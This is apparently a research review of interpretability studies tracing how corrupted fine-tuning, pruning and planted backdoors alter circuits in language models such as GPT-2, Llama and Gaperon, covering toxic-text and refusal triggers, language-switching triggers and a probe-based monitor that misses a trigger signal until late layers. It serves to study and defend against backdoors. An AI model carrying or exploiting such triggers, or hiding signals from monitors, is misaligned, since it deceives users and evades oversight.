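This doesn't exactly fit either side of the argument about heads and edges, but it suggests how the two could be compatible. The heads that act on the cue were already present in the pretrained model, and their own query and output weights account for little of the difference between that model and the assistant. Reinforcement learning mostly changed the attention in the layers just below these heads, and so changed the information that reaches them.

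It also shows two ways in which a before-and-after comparison can mislead. First, four of the six pretrained models could barely answer questions in chat format, which left few correct answers for a cue to overturn. In that format, post-training seemed to add cue-following in four models, but in plain text, which both versions can read, the increase reversed or disappeared in three of those four. Second, harmless examples alone produced the unwanted behaviour. If the same 200 examples had included a few poisoned ones, an investigator without a clean fine-tune in the same chat format could easily have blamed the poison.

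## Tracing corrupted task data to attention heads and MLP layers

Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 small on corrupted indirect-object sentences, with the same settings as their clean fine-tune. Clean training had strengthened the existing functions of the circuit's heads. After corrupted training, the circuit still used many of the same heads, but their functions changed depending on which name in the sentence was wrong.

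### Three corrupted datasets

The researchers generated the sentences from 15 patterns and 100 first names. For each corrupted dataset, they changed one name in the second half of the sentence, which should read "Mark gave flowers to Rebecca". They trained at a learning rate of 1e-5.

| Corrupted data | Example of the second half | Heads it was meant to disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Random final name | "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie" | Name movers or S-inhibition heads |
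| Subject's name as the answer | "Mark gave flowers to Mark" | S-inhibition heads and name movers |
| Second subject replaced | "Tim gave flowers to Rebecca" | Duplicate-token and induction heads |

Chhabra and colleagues are inconsistent about what the random-name data targets. In the main text they say it is the name movers' copying, but in an appendix they say it is the S-inhibition heads.

### Cross-model patching with patterns and with outputs

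To find which heads carried the damage, the researchers used cross-model patching as an insertion test. They inserted activations from the corrupted model into the original, one head at a time, and measured the change in the logit difference.

Cross-model patching works only if the two models encode information in a similar way. Fine-tuning could encode a name along a direction that the original model's later layers don't use, so patching even an important head would have no effect. Prakash and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models' activations were compatible with the original Llama-7B. Inserting only the outputs of the heads that pass on the right object's position raised the original model's accuracy, though by less than inserting the outputs of the heads that fetch the object.

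One can insert either a head's attention pattern or its whole output. In the equations below, the superscripts show whether the attention weights $A$, the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ and the residual stream $x$ come from the original or the corrupted model:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{no patch:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_j A_{ij}^{\text{orig}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{orig}}\, x_j^{\text{orig}} \\
\text{pattern patch:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_j A_{ij}^{\text{corr}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{orig}}\, x_j^{\text{orig}} \\
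\text{output patch:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_j A_{ij}^{\text{corr}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{corr}}\, x_j^{\text{corr}}
\end{aligned}$$

The pattern patch changes only where the head looks. The output patch also changes what it writes.

Patching a head's attention pattern can have the opposite effect from patching its output. Suppose a head gives "Mark" an attention weight of 0.1 and lowers the logit difference by 2 for each unit of attention, so it contributes −0.2. Fine-tuning raises the weight to 0.9 but also changes what the head writes, so each unit of attention now adds 1. The pattern patch combines the new weight with the old effect per unit, giving −1.8, and the head looks harmful. The output patch includes both changes and gives +0.9, so the head looks helpful.

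Chhabra and colleagues found such a disagreement at head 8.11, which was not in the original circuit. In the model trained to answer with the subject's name, this head had become a name mover that copied the subject. Inserting its attention pattern into the original model lowered the logit difference, but inserting its output raised it. The researchers explain that the head's two halves work independently, and they count its overall contribution as negative because it copies the wrong name.

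That conclusion doesn't follow from the patches alone. The output already combines both halves, so the rise is the head's whole effect on the original model. If the same output harms the right answer in the corrupted model, then that model's later layers must process it differently. This is plausible because the original model's S-inhibition heads, two of which are in layer 8, also write information about "Mark" at the end of the sentence, and this makes the name movers attend less to "Mark". A new signal about "Mark" from head 8.11 might have the same effect on them. Path patching from head 8.11 to the name movers' queries could test this.

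### Random final names

When the final name is random, the data doesn't reward any particular name. If all names come up equally often, the best prediction gives each of them the same probability, and after three epochs the model was close to doing so. Chhabra and colleagues list its five highest logits for the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to":

| Name | Logit |
|---|---|
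| Mary | 21.70 |
| Elizabeth | 21.40 |
| Melissa | 21.34 |
| Christine | 21.24 |
| Stephanie | 21.08 |

The right name's logit is only 0.30 higher than that of "Elizabeth", so the right name is about 1.35 times as probable. The usual logit difference instead compares the right name with the subject's name, "John". "John" is not among the top five predictions, so its logit is at most 21.08 and the usual difference on this prompt is at least 0.62. All five predictions are women's names, so some information about "Mary" may still be reaching the output, though one prompt is very weak evidence for that.

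This model would pass a test that checked only its top answer, even though its circuit was already badly damaged. The name movers could no longer copy the right name, and with longer training the small remaining preference for that name disappeared too.

Chhabra and colleagues trace the damage to the S-inhibition heads. In the original model, these heads make the name movers attend less to "Mark". In the corrupted model, they suppress attention to both names, which leaves the name movers with little to copy. The backup and negative name movers are also damaged. A single change in the S-inhibition heads could explain all of this, because those heads act on the queries of the later heads.

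This explanation is based on the large changes in the S-inhibition heads' own attention patterns. A more direct test would restore only these heads' original outputs in the corrupted model and check whether the name movers start copying again. Chhabra and colleagues describe cross-model patches only in the opposite direction, from the corrupted model into the original.

### The subject's name as the answer

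Training on sentences such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark" had a much larger effect on the logit difference, which fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five epochs. At −11.06, the subject's name is about 64,000 times as probable as the correct name. Three epochs of clean training had raised the difference to +11.56.

Fine-tuning *reversed* the function of the name mover heads and *suppressed* that of the S-inhibition heads, weakening it almost to nothing. Head 9.9, a name mover, used to attend to "Rebecca" and raise its score. After fine-tuning, it attended to "Mark", raised the score of "Mark" and lowered that of "Rebecca". The S-inhibition heads still slightly biased where the name movers attended, but replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with averages hardly changed the logit difference.

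Ablating a head in the corrupted model can show whether its function has been suppressed or reversed. Removing a suppressed head makes little difference, while removing a reversed one should help the model reach the right answer, unless other heads take over its function. Measuring only the size of the change in a head's contribution would miss this distinction. A fall from +2 to 0 is as large as a fall from +1 to −1, but only in the second case does the head now push the model away from the right answer.

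The negative name movers also reversed, now lowering the score of "Mark" instead of "Rebecca", so they still opposed the name movers. Chhabra and colleagues found this counter-intuitive, since these heads had already been lowering the score of the right name. They suggest that the two types of head are "intertwined" and call for more research on the relationship.

Earlier work could explain this without the negative name movers having learned anything new. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied what one of these heads, 10.7, does across ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier word and lowers its score. In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers may predict "love" again, and lowering its score makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head did except this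 suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

On this account, the head suppresses whichever name the name movers copy. McDougall and colleagues tested this on indirect-object sentences by replacing the name movers' input to the negative name movers with input from sentences containing three unrelated names. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 then attended almost equally to the correct name and the subject's name, with differences of 0.08 and 0.0006 respectively. So if fine-tuning makes the name movers copy "Mark", the negative name movers should start suppressing "Mark" even if their own weights don't change. An investigator who lists both types of head as corrupted may therefore count one change twice.

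The S-inhibition heads' loss of influence may have contributed to the wrong answer. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the same task in Pythia models at many points during pretraining. Early on, the models temporarily prefer the repeated name because heads that copy it develop before heads that suppress it. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time and had a logit difference of −0.75. The head that later did the most to suppress the repeated name then put less than 1% of its attention on the second mention, compared with 93% by the end of training.

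Dahiya and Blondin then copied that one head's weights from the finished model into the early one. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, closing 35% of the gap between the early and finished models. In two larger models, the same kind of transplant closed 41% and 68% of the gap. In these models, then, a preference for the repeated name is roughly what results when copying works without suppression.

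Something similar may happen when toxic fine-tuning disables the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, but it could explain only part of the damage. None of the three early Pythia models had an average logit difference below −0.76, far from −11.06. The rest of the damage presumably comes from changes that make the name movers attend to "Mark" and copy it strongly, as they do in the corrupted model.

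### A changed subject and an unchanged answer

The remaining dataset gives the second half of the sentence a new subject, as in "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Tim gave flowers to Rebecca". No name occurs twice before the answer, so the duplicate-token and induction heads have nothing to detect. Chhabra and colleagues expected this to disrupt these heads, but report no statistically significant change in the model's mechanisms at any length of training they tried. They leave explaining this result to future work.

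The most likely reason is that the final answer stays the same. Training still reinforces the name movers for copying "Rebecca", and no training example pairs a repeated name with a wrong answer. The heads that detect repetition have nothing to detect in these sentences, so they don't contribute to the prediction and training changes them little. The old circuit therefore still works on an ordinary sentence in which "Mark" appears twice.

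These sentences are very close to the contrast sentences with three unrelated names that researchers use when patching. Such a sentence switches off part of the circuit for one run, but training on it doesn't necessarily remove that part. The result is therefore weak evidence that these heads resist corruption. A better test would use training data that rewards a different answer *because* a name occurs twice.

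The MLP layers seemed to matter little for any of the indirect-object data. Chhabra and colleagues patched them one at a time in both damaged models and found that only the first made a major contribution. In GPT-2 small, that layer works almost as an extension of the token embedding. The same was true of the original model and the clean fine-tune.

### The greater-than task

The greater-than task, in which the model must give a year later than the start year, produced a different result. In the original circuit, according to *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and MLP layers then compare years. MLPs 9 and 10 directly raise the scores of all later years, MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the next 50, and MLP 8 works mainly through the other MLPs.

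Chhabra and colleagues corrupted the training examples by putting the end year before the start year, as in a war that lasted "from the year 1713 to the year 1712". They measured the total probability of later years minus the total probability of earlier ones. This difference was 95% after three epochs of clean training and −97% after three epochs of corrupted training.

They then searched for the circuit again, using attribution with integrated gradients. Most of the attention heads were no longer in it. Head 8.1 remained and worked much as before, still attending strongly to the start year and raising that year's score. The researchers examined the MLP in layer 9 with the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens it promotes. For each start year, the layer now promoted earlier years instead of later ones. Other MLP layers had changed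 in the same way.

The components that read the start year either kept the same function or stopped contributing, while the components that made the comparison reversed it. This makes sense because the reversed task still depends on the start year and changes only the direction of the comparison.

The evidence is weaker than for the names. A head can drop out of a circuit because its score falls below a cut-off, even if it still has some effect. A model that always answered with a very early year, such as 1701, could also produce the −97%, and it would hardly need to use the start year. The pattern in layer 9 is evidence against this, because the favoured years varied with the start year. But the logit lens shows only a layer's direct effect on the output, and Chhabra and colleagues describe no cross-model patching for this task.

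Even so, the two tasks suggest that the damage occurs mainly in the components that did the task in the original model. Fine-tuning changed the attention heads in the indirect-object task, where heads choose the name, and changed the MLP layers most in the year task, where MLP layers compare the years. An investigator has no reason to expect one type of component to carry corruption in general, and would do better to start by finding which components produced the right answer before fine-tuning.

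### Circuit inversion after pruning

A model can show much the same pattern of damage without any corrupted data. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2 small, setting some of its weights to zero to make it more compact, and did no further training. In one version, they removed 30% of the MLP neurons, selected by the size of their weights, and left every attention head unchanged. Accuracy on indirect-object sentences fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, and the logit difference fell from 2.94 to −2.48.

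All 26 heads of the circuit kept their weights, but the name movers now attended to the wrong name. Head 9.6 gave 65% of its attention to the subject and 5% to the right name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this circuit inversion. They argue that the heads could still copy, but the damaged MLP layers had corrupted the residual stream, which determines what the heads copy.

The paper attributes the damage to the removal of the largest neurons, but this is doubtful because the method it describes removes the neurons with the smallest weights. The measurements of the attention heads don't depend on that explanation.

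| Direct contribution to the logit difference | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.58 | −1.10 |
| Backup name movers | +0.43 | −0.51 |
| Negative name movers | −2.09 | +0.48 |

The last figure in the table is calculated from a reported percentage. A positive contribution from the negative name movers favours the correct name, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka treat the change in these heads as part of the harm. Copy suppression also predicts a positive contribution, because once the name movers copy the subject's name, the negative name movers should suppress it.

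The name movers and negative name movers exchanged targets in the pruned model, as they did in the model trained on "Mark gave flowers to Mark", even though the pruned model's heads kept their original weights. The exchange therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning changed the weights of either type of head. Fine-tuning may instead have changed something earlier in the network that determines where they attend.

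The result also weakens the evidence that MLP layers contribute little to the indirect-object damage. Patching one MLP layer at a time had almost no effect in the corrupted models, but removing neurons across all the layers inverted the circuit. Small changes spread over several MLP layers could also invert it, and patching one layer at a time could miss them.

Pruning and corrupted training also had different effects. Pruning damaged the model generally, raising its perplexity on simple stories, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 11.5 to 74.6. Removing 70% of the neurons instead of 30% brought the logit difference back up to −0.69, apparently because the signal for the wrong answer weakened along with the signal for the right one. Corrupted training lowered the difference much further, to −11.06, which is less surprising because each training example rewards the wrong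 answer, whereas pruning doesn't reward any answer.

On the greater-than task, Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the same neuron pruning cut accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%. Removing 30% of the attention heads, also selected by the size of their weights, left accuracy at 66.1%. These results come from a different kind of damage, and they fit the finding that MLP layers do the comparison.

### Swapping weights to find the source

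Cross-model patching can't easily distinguish a head that fine-tuning has changed from one that passes on a change from an earlier layer, because the inserted activation depends on every earlier layer of the corrupted model.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, proposed swapping the weights instead. They put one component's fine-tuned weights into the original model and left everything else as it was. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

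$$E_w(c) = \frac{F(M_{\text{orig}}^{\,c \leftarrow \text{tuned}}) - F(M_{\text{orig}})}{F(M_{\text{tuned}}) - F(M_{\text{orig}})}$$

For damage to the indirect-object task, $F$ could be the logit difference. Sun and colleagues studied how models learn to follow instructions, such as a request to answer in capital letters, so they measured how closely the model's internal state matched a direction associated with following the instruction. Every earlier component keeps its original weights, so a component's score doesn't include changes that it merely passes on.

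On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified mainly MLP neurons in the early layers. Removing the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them alone brought little of it back. Restoring the early neurons brought back much more. The heads seemed to gather and route a signal that the neurons created, and tracing backwards from the top 20 heads often led to the same neurons.

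This result shows that the components with the strongest effects in activation patching need not be the ones whose weights matter most. It comes from ordinary instruction training, so it doesn't show where toxic fine-tuning makes its changes. To find which weights carry the corruption in the "Mark gave flowers to Mark" case, one could put the corrupted weights of the name movers alone into the original model, then do the same separately for the S-inhibition heads, the negative name movers and the MLP layers. Dahiya and Blondin's transplants were a test of this kind.

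Weight swapping can also miss components that work only in combination. If a head's new weights work only when an earlier component has also changed, swapping either one alone will show little effect. The investigator then has to swap them together, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of components.

### How localised is the damage?

Chhabra and colleagues conclude that toxic fine-tuning makes very localised changes that alter the existing circuit instead of adding new mechanisms. Their evidence supports a more modest claim well. Components that produced the right answer before fine-tuning helped produce the wrong one afterwards, and inserting the circuit heads' corrupted activations into the original model had some of the largest effects.

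Whether the damage is confined to those components is much less certain. The datasets were designed to disturb particular heads in a known circuit, so changes in those heads were expected. Most of the detailed analysis also focused on heads in that circuit, so it is good evidence of how they changed but weak evidence that nothing else did.

Besides head 8.11, patching showed changes in a few heads from outside the original circuit, which the researchers interpret as copies of the corrupted mechanism. Clean training also added heads, so a few additions are expected, but they mean that some of the damage lies outside the original circuit.

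Chhabra and colleagues also don't report how much of the fall from 3.55 to −11.06 the original circuit's heads account for together. Adding up the effects of single patches wouldn't give this figure, because the heads depend on one another and some compensate when others change. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%, which is not an especially small share, and the study doesn't compare it with random sets of heads of the same size.

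Corrupted training can reuse an existing mechanism and still have distributed effects. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had memorised wrong answers in four-digit addition and in two-step questions about relations. The models still computed the intermediate results when they gave a memorised wrong answer, and interfering with that reasoning also impaired the memorised answers. This supports the idea that corrupted training builds on existing mechanisms. But the memorised answers were encoded in a distributed way, and in the addition task they depended on slight shifts in existing patterns of neuron activity.

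The difference may come from the kind of error. A few heads can implement a simple rule like "always give the subject's name" by attending to the other name. Arbitrary wrong answers follow no rule, so the model has to store something about each example. The random final names are also arbitrary, but after three epochs the model seems mostly to have learned that no name was more likely than another. If it trained long enough to memorise which random name went with which sentence, the damage might well spread further.

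Finally, the experiments cover two tasks in one small model. Both tasks have single-token answers, and researchers had mapped both circuits before anyone damaged them. Larger models may have more components that can do the same job, which would give fine-tuning more ways to produce the same wrong answer.

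## Tracing a backdoor from its trigger to the output

A backdoor is easier to trace than a corrupted task because a single model shows both the normal and the triggered behaviour. Studying a corrupted task requires comparing two models, and many of the differences between them are unrelated to the wrong answer. With a backdoor, the investigator runs the corrupted model on the same sentence with and without the trigger. The weights are the same in both runs, so every difference in the activations comes from the input, and activation patching between the runs shows which differences affect the output. To avoid unrelated differences, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared runs of one poisoned model rather than a clean model with a poisoned one.

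The input without the trigger needs care because leaving the trigger out also shortens the sentence, and any strange phrase will alter some activations. Lasnier and colleagues studied triggers made of three Latin words, so for each real trigger they wrote ten fake Latin ones that matched it word by word in number of tokens. If a head responds to the real trigger but not to the fakes, it is unlikely to be responding to Latin in general.

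Comparing a model's runs with and without the trigger shows which components the trigger acts through. Finding which weights the fine-tuning changed still requires the original model.

A fall in the attack success rate means little by itself, because a model that outputs gibberish also has a success rate of zero. Researchers therefore also check the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs for the same task and on general tests of knowledge or reasoning. They may also measure the accidental trigger rate, or how often the planted behaviour appears without the trigger.

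### Early MLP layers in GPT-2

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), Lamparth and Reuel made an early attempt to find the components behind a backdoor. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers, to write toxic text after a three-word trigger phrase. They measured the backdoor's success rate as the average toxicity probability that a classifier gave to the outputs. This was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it, so the backdoor was fairly weak.

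They then mean-ablated one module at a time, using averages from inputs without the trigger. The table gives the success rate after each ablation. Ablating modules after layer 8 had no significant effect.

| Layer | Attention removed | MLP removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
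| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Removing the first MLP layer brought the rate to zero only because the model could no longer write coherent text. Of the other MLPs, those in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 mattered most. Removing any one of them still left a rate of 0.13 to 0.19, so no single MLP layer held the whole backdoor. In contrast, Lamparth and Reuel had found that removing any one MLP from three-layer toy models stopped the planted behaviour completely.

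The effects of the layers also overlap. Removing the MLP in layer 2 lowered the rate by 0.13, and removing the one in layer 3 lowered it by 0.16. Removing both lowered the rate only to 0.12, hardly lower than removing layer 3's MLP alone. If the effects added up, the rate would have fallen to zero.

Lamparth and Reuel tested the two layers further by replacing each with a much simpler linear function, built from the two main directions in which the layer's outputs varied. This raised the rate from 0.12 back to 0.19, which restored part of the backdoor. When they put such replacements into a GPT-2 Medium that had never had a backdoor, the rate was only 0.03, or 0.06 when they also altered its embeddings of the trigger words. The two layers clearly contribute to the backdoor, but there is little evidence that they are enough to produce it.

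The same study is one of the few to directly test protecting a component during toxic fine-tuning. Freezing the MLP in layer 2 lowered the backdoor's success rate from 0.29 to 0.14. But freezing the MLP in layer 13 had the same effect, and freezing the one in layer 16 or 22 lowered the rate to 0.12. Nothing in those three later layers had appeared important under ablation. So a lower success rate after freezing a layer's MLP doesn't show that the layer would otherwise have carried the backdoor.

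### Attention to the trigger

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes an effect in backdoored text classifiers called attention focus drifting, in which attention heads shift their focus to the trigger when it is present. In one example, a head attends mainly to "brilliant" in a film review, but shifts to the trigger word "entirely" when that word is added. Heads that normally attend to punctuation-like separator tokens can drift in the same way. Pruning the drifting heads made the classifiers more accurate on triggered inputs, which suggests that at least some of these heads help cause the wrong answers.

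This sign is less useful when the trigger is a whole sentence or a style of writing, because there is no single word for a head to attend to. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead compared the heads' attention patterns with each other. They planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama2-7B and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of heads, which is 1 when two patterns have the same shape. On ordinary inputs, the cutoff for the most similar 1% of pairs was between 0.89 and 0.93, depending on the backdoor. On triggered inputs, it rose to between 0.97 and 0.995.

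Jin and colleagues suggest that the trigger is such a simple cue for the answer that many heads attend to it and ignore the rest of the text. But they measured attention from the generated words back to the prompt, and a successful trigger changes those words, so some of the similarity could be a result of the planted output rather than a cause of it. Comparing attention at the last prompt token, before the model has written anything, would help distinguish the two explanations.

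A more direct test is to interfere with an attention head and see whether the backdoor still works. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this in Qwen2.5-7B by shrinking a head's query-key scores almost to zero. The head then attends almost equally to every available position, so it still passes on information but can no longer select the trigger. In the layers where the backdoors were most sensitive, doing this to a single head cut attack success by 38% to 60%.

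These percentages can't be each head's share of the backdoor. For the original trigger, the drops ranged from 39.8% to 43.2%, so any three heads would account for more than the whole effect. It is also surprising that different heads in a layer matter almost equally. One explanation is that the backdoor depends on a signal that nearly any disturbance to the layer disrupts. If so, the result is stronger evidence that the layer is sensitive than that particular heads carry the backdoor.

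Later fine-tuning can even change which layer a backdoor depends on. When Lin and colleagues trained two further backdoors into the same model, the critical layer for the original trigger moved from layer 18 to layer 4. Flattening one head in layer 4 cut success by 72% to 99%. A map of a backdoor therefore applies only to the version of the model that the investigator tested.

### Searching with learned masks

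Removing components one at a time can miss groups that work together. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a mask over the whole network, with a switch for every unit. Each unit is a single output of a weight matrix in an attention or MLP layer. The approach resembles Edge Pruning, but masks units instead of edges.

A switch has to be either on or off, but training by gradients needs quantities that change smoothly. Each unit $u$ therefore has an adjustable number $z_u$, which a sigmoid function turns into a value $m_u$ between 0 and 1. The switch $\hat m_u$ is on if that value is above 0.5:

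$$m_u = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_u), \qquad \hat m_u = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m_u > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A small change in $z_u$ usually leaves the switch where it is, so the true gradient is zero and training would get no guidance. The straight-through estimator gets round this by using a different rule in each direction:

$$m_u^{\text{ste}} = m_u + \mathrm{sg}(\hat m_u - m_u)$$

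The function $\mathrm{sg}$ leaves its input unchanged but has a gradient of zero. In the forward pass, the two $m_u$ terms cancel and the unit is fully on or off. In the backward pass, only the first $m_u$ contributes to the gradient, so training can adjust $z_u$ as if the switch were continuous. For example, if $z_u$ starts at 0.2, $m_u$ is 0.55 and the unit is on. If training lowers $z_u$ to −0.1, $m_u$ becomes 0.475 and the unit switches off.

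For backdoors, Yu and colleagues trained two masks together. One defines a clean subgraph that has to give ordinary answers with or without the trigger. The other defines a backdoor circuit that has to give the planted answer when the trigger is present but shouldn't reproduce the model's ordinary answers when it is absent. Another term in the training objective favours a large clean subgraph and a small backdoor circuit, and penalises units that belong to both.

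The researchers planted three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using LoRA, then trained the masks on 100 examples per backdoor. The table shows attack success before and after they removed every unit outside the clean subgraph.

| Planted behaviour | Units removed | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.42% | 100% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.4% |
| Answering harmful requests | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% |
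| Mislabelling news articles | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% |

Removing the refusal backdoor left the model's other abilities mostly intact. Its score on school mathematics problems went from 72.5% to 72.0%, and its score on a broad knowledge test from 68.8% to 67.2%. It also answered triggered requests normally again, with wording that overlapped with the reference answers about as much as the original model's did. However, the overlap on ordinary requests from the same dataset fell from 80.2% to 72.1%, so the removal did some harm.

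The mislabelling backdoor was the hardest to remove. Its trigger was a poetic style rather than a fixed string, and recognising a style may involve more of the network. Some of the remaining errors could be ordinary mistakes, since the original model might also misclassify news written as poetry.

Yu and colleagues' test without the straight-through estimator shows why the checks on other abilities matter. The resulting mask removed only 0.10% of the units but destroyed the model, which solved none of the mathematics problems and scored 25.9% on the knowledge test, where guessing would give 25%. The backdoor was destroyed too, so attack success was 0.0% on both datasets, which on its own would make the mask look better than the full method.

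### Triggers that switch the language

The most detailed maps of a backdoor come from Gaperon, a family of English–French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. During pretraining, not fine-tuning, its developers planted two harmless triggers, one that makes the model continue an English text in French and another that makes it switch to German. No version of these models exists from before the backdoor, and a backdoor that develops alongside a model's other abilities may use different components from one added later.

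Lasnier and colleagues asked whether the triggers use the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. To find the trigger heads, they patched each head's average output after the real trigger into runs with a fake one, and measured how much more probable the right French or German continuation became. To find the language heads, they used no triggers and patched from texts that began in the target language into texts that began in English. They then compared the ten strongest heads on each list, using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. With $x$ shared heads, it is:

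$$J = \frac{x}{20 - x}$$

The index for each trigger and its own language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. For two random lists, the expected index is below 0.01. The heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, were also largely the same as those for French and German, so planting the triggers probably didn't create the language heads.

The evidence that the model depends on the shared heads is mixed. Removing them made German text harder for the model to predict, both after the trigger and after an ordinary German opening. Removing the equivalent heads for French had almost no effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it.

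*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model from start to finish. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's three words, which make up nine tokens, into the last position, where the model predicts the next word. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for only 20% to 25%.

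These early heads seem to assemble each word before combining the words. When the researchers scrambled the nine tokens, the trigger mostly stopped working and none of the early heads had an appreciable effect. When they kept each word intact and reordered the words, four of the five new orders still worked at least 96% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the original. The fifth, a complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time.

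From there, the signal travels through the middle layers in a form that Kulumba and colleagues could not identify as French. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate the language from the residual stream at each layer. The probes correctly identified ordinary French throughout the network, but on triggered text they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and later layers, and near 1 only at the end. Replacing the residual stream at the last position, at any layer, with its value from a run with a corrupted trigger still stopped the switch to French, which shows that the signal was present even where the probes missed it.

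Kulumba and colleagues show that a monitor trained to recognise ordinary French would miss this backdoor until the last layers. They also describe the signal as orthogonal, or at right angles, to the model's natural direction for French, but their measurements don't establish this. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to detect with probes, different pairs of French and English sentences gave inconsistent directions, so there was no stable French direction to compare it with.

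The MLP in the last layer then turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Restoring its output alone recovered about 62% of the difference between English and French, three times as much as restoring any other component. This result hardly changed when the researchers corrupted the trigger with ordinary English words instead of random noise, although the size of some effects in early layers does depend on the method of corruption.

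The two studies partly disagree about what happens in between. In the same model, Lasnier and colleagues' shared heads for French include one in layer 27 and two in layer 30. Kulumba and colleagues found no component between layers 8 and 30 that consistently strengthened the signal, though attention in layer 17 had a large and unstable effect. Lasnier and colleagues measured the probability of one next token, while Kulumba and colleagues averaged over sets of French and English tokens and patched whole attention layers outside the early layers. Late heads could help choose the right French word while having little effect on whether the model writes in French, but neither group tested this.

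In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) divided the signal into smaller parts using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features. They counted a feature as a detector if it was active on triggered text but not on translation requests or ordinary documents. To test whether a detector also controlled the behaviour, they removed it from triggered runs and added it to untriggered ones.

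Many features detected the trigger almost perfectly but had no effect on the output language. Such features were common in the outputs of attention and MLP layers, while those that did affect the language were mainly in the residual stream. The effect of removing features also depended on the type of autoencoder. When trained on data with extra triggered examples, both types tested had features in layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model that identified the French trigger without error. Removing the selected features lowered the rate of switching to French by 79 percentage points with one type but only 6 with the other.

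Heads that attend to a trigger may likewise be useful for detecting a backdoor without controlling it.

### Borrowed or new components

Yu and colleagues conclude that backdoors rely on specialised circuits separate from a model's normal abilities, while Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers take over components the model already uses. They may disagree partly because they looked at different stages between trigger and output. No ordinary task requires a model to recognise one particular Latin phrase, so training must have created something new to recognise it, even if it did so using general-purpose heads. The model could already produce French, and the evidence that backdoors reuse existing components is strongest near the output.

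The SafeSeek masks give weaker evidence for separation than the conclusion suggests. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, the backdoor circuit contains about 1.7% of the model's units, and its overlap with the clean subgraph contains 1.70% of them, so at least 97% of the backdoor circuit is also in the clean subgraph. Yu and colleagues treat the overlap as small, but it is small only as a share of the whole model. The pattern is the same for Qwen3-8B and for the other backdoors.

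An overlap this large doesn't prove borrowing either. The clean subgraph keeps 99.58% of the units, so even a randomly placed backdoor circuit would lie almost entirely inside it. The training objective offers weak evidence of borrowing. With the chosen weights, the penalty is 1 for keeping a backdoor unit in the clean subgraph and only 0.5 for removing it. So training should have removed these units unless the clean subgraph needed them or 100 examples were too few to show whether it did.

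The same figures show that most of the units whose removal stops the backdoor are outside the circuit that produces the planted refusals by itself. The researchers removed 0.42% of the units, and at most about an eighth of those can belong to that circuit. This is possible because the circuit runs without the units that promote ordinary answers, so it may not need everything that the backdoor needs in the full model. "The backdoor circuit" therefore refers to two different sets of units, the set that produces the refusals by itself and the set whose removal stops them, and one can't use the small size of the first to describe the second.

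A mask that preserves general abilities can still remove components that the backdoor shares with normal behaviour. If the refusal backdoor uses the components that normally produce refusals of harmful requests, removing them would weaken ordinary refusal, and tests of mathematics and general knowledge wouldn't detect that. The relevant test is to measure the natural version of the planted behaviour, as Lasnier and colleagues did when they removed the shared heads and measured ordinary German as well as triggered German.

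Training a mask to separate two behaviours can show that some separation exists, but not that the model itself keeps them separate. The training objective rewards separation, and there are a huge number of combinations of units to search, since even 0.42% of the units in a model of this size amounts to thousands. One useful control would be to run the same search on the original model, which has no backdoor. If the search found a mask that made this model refuse whenever the trigger appeared, the mask itself would be creating the behaviour.

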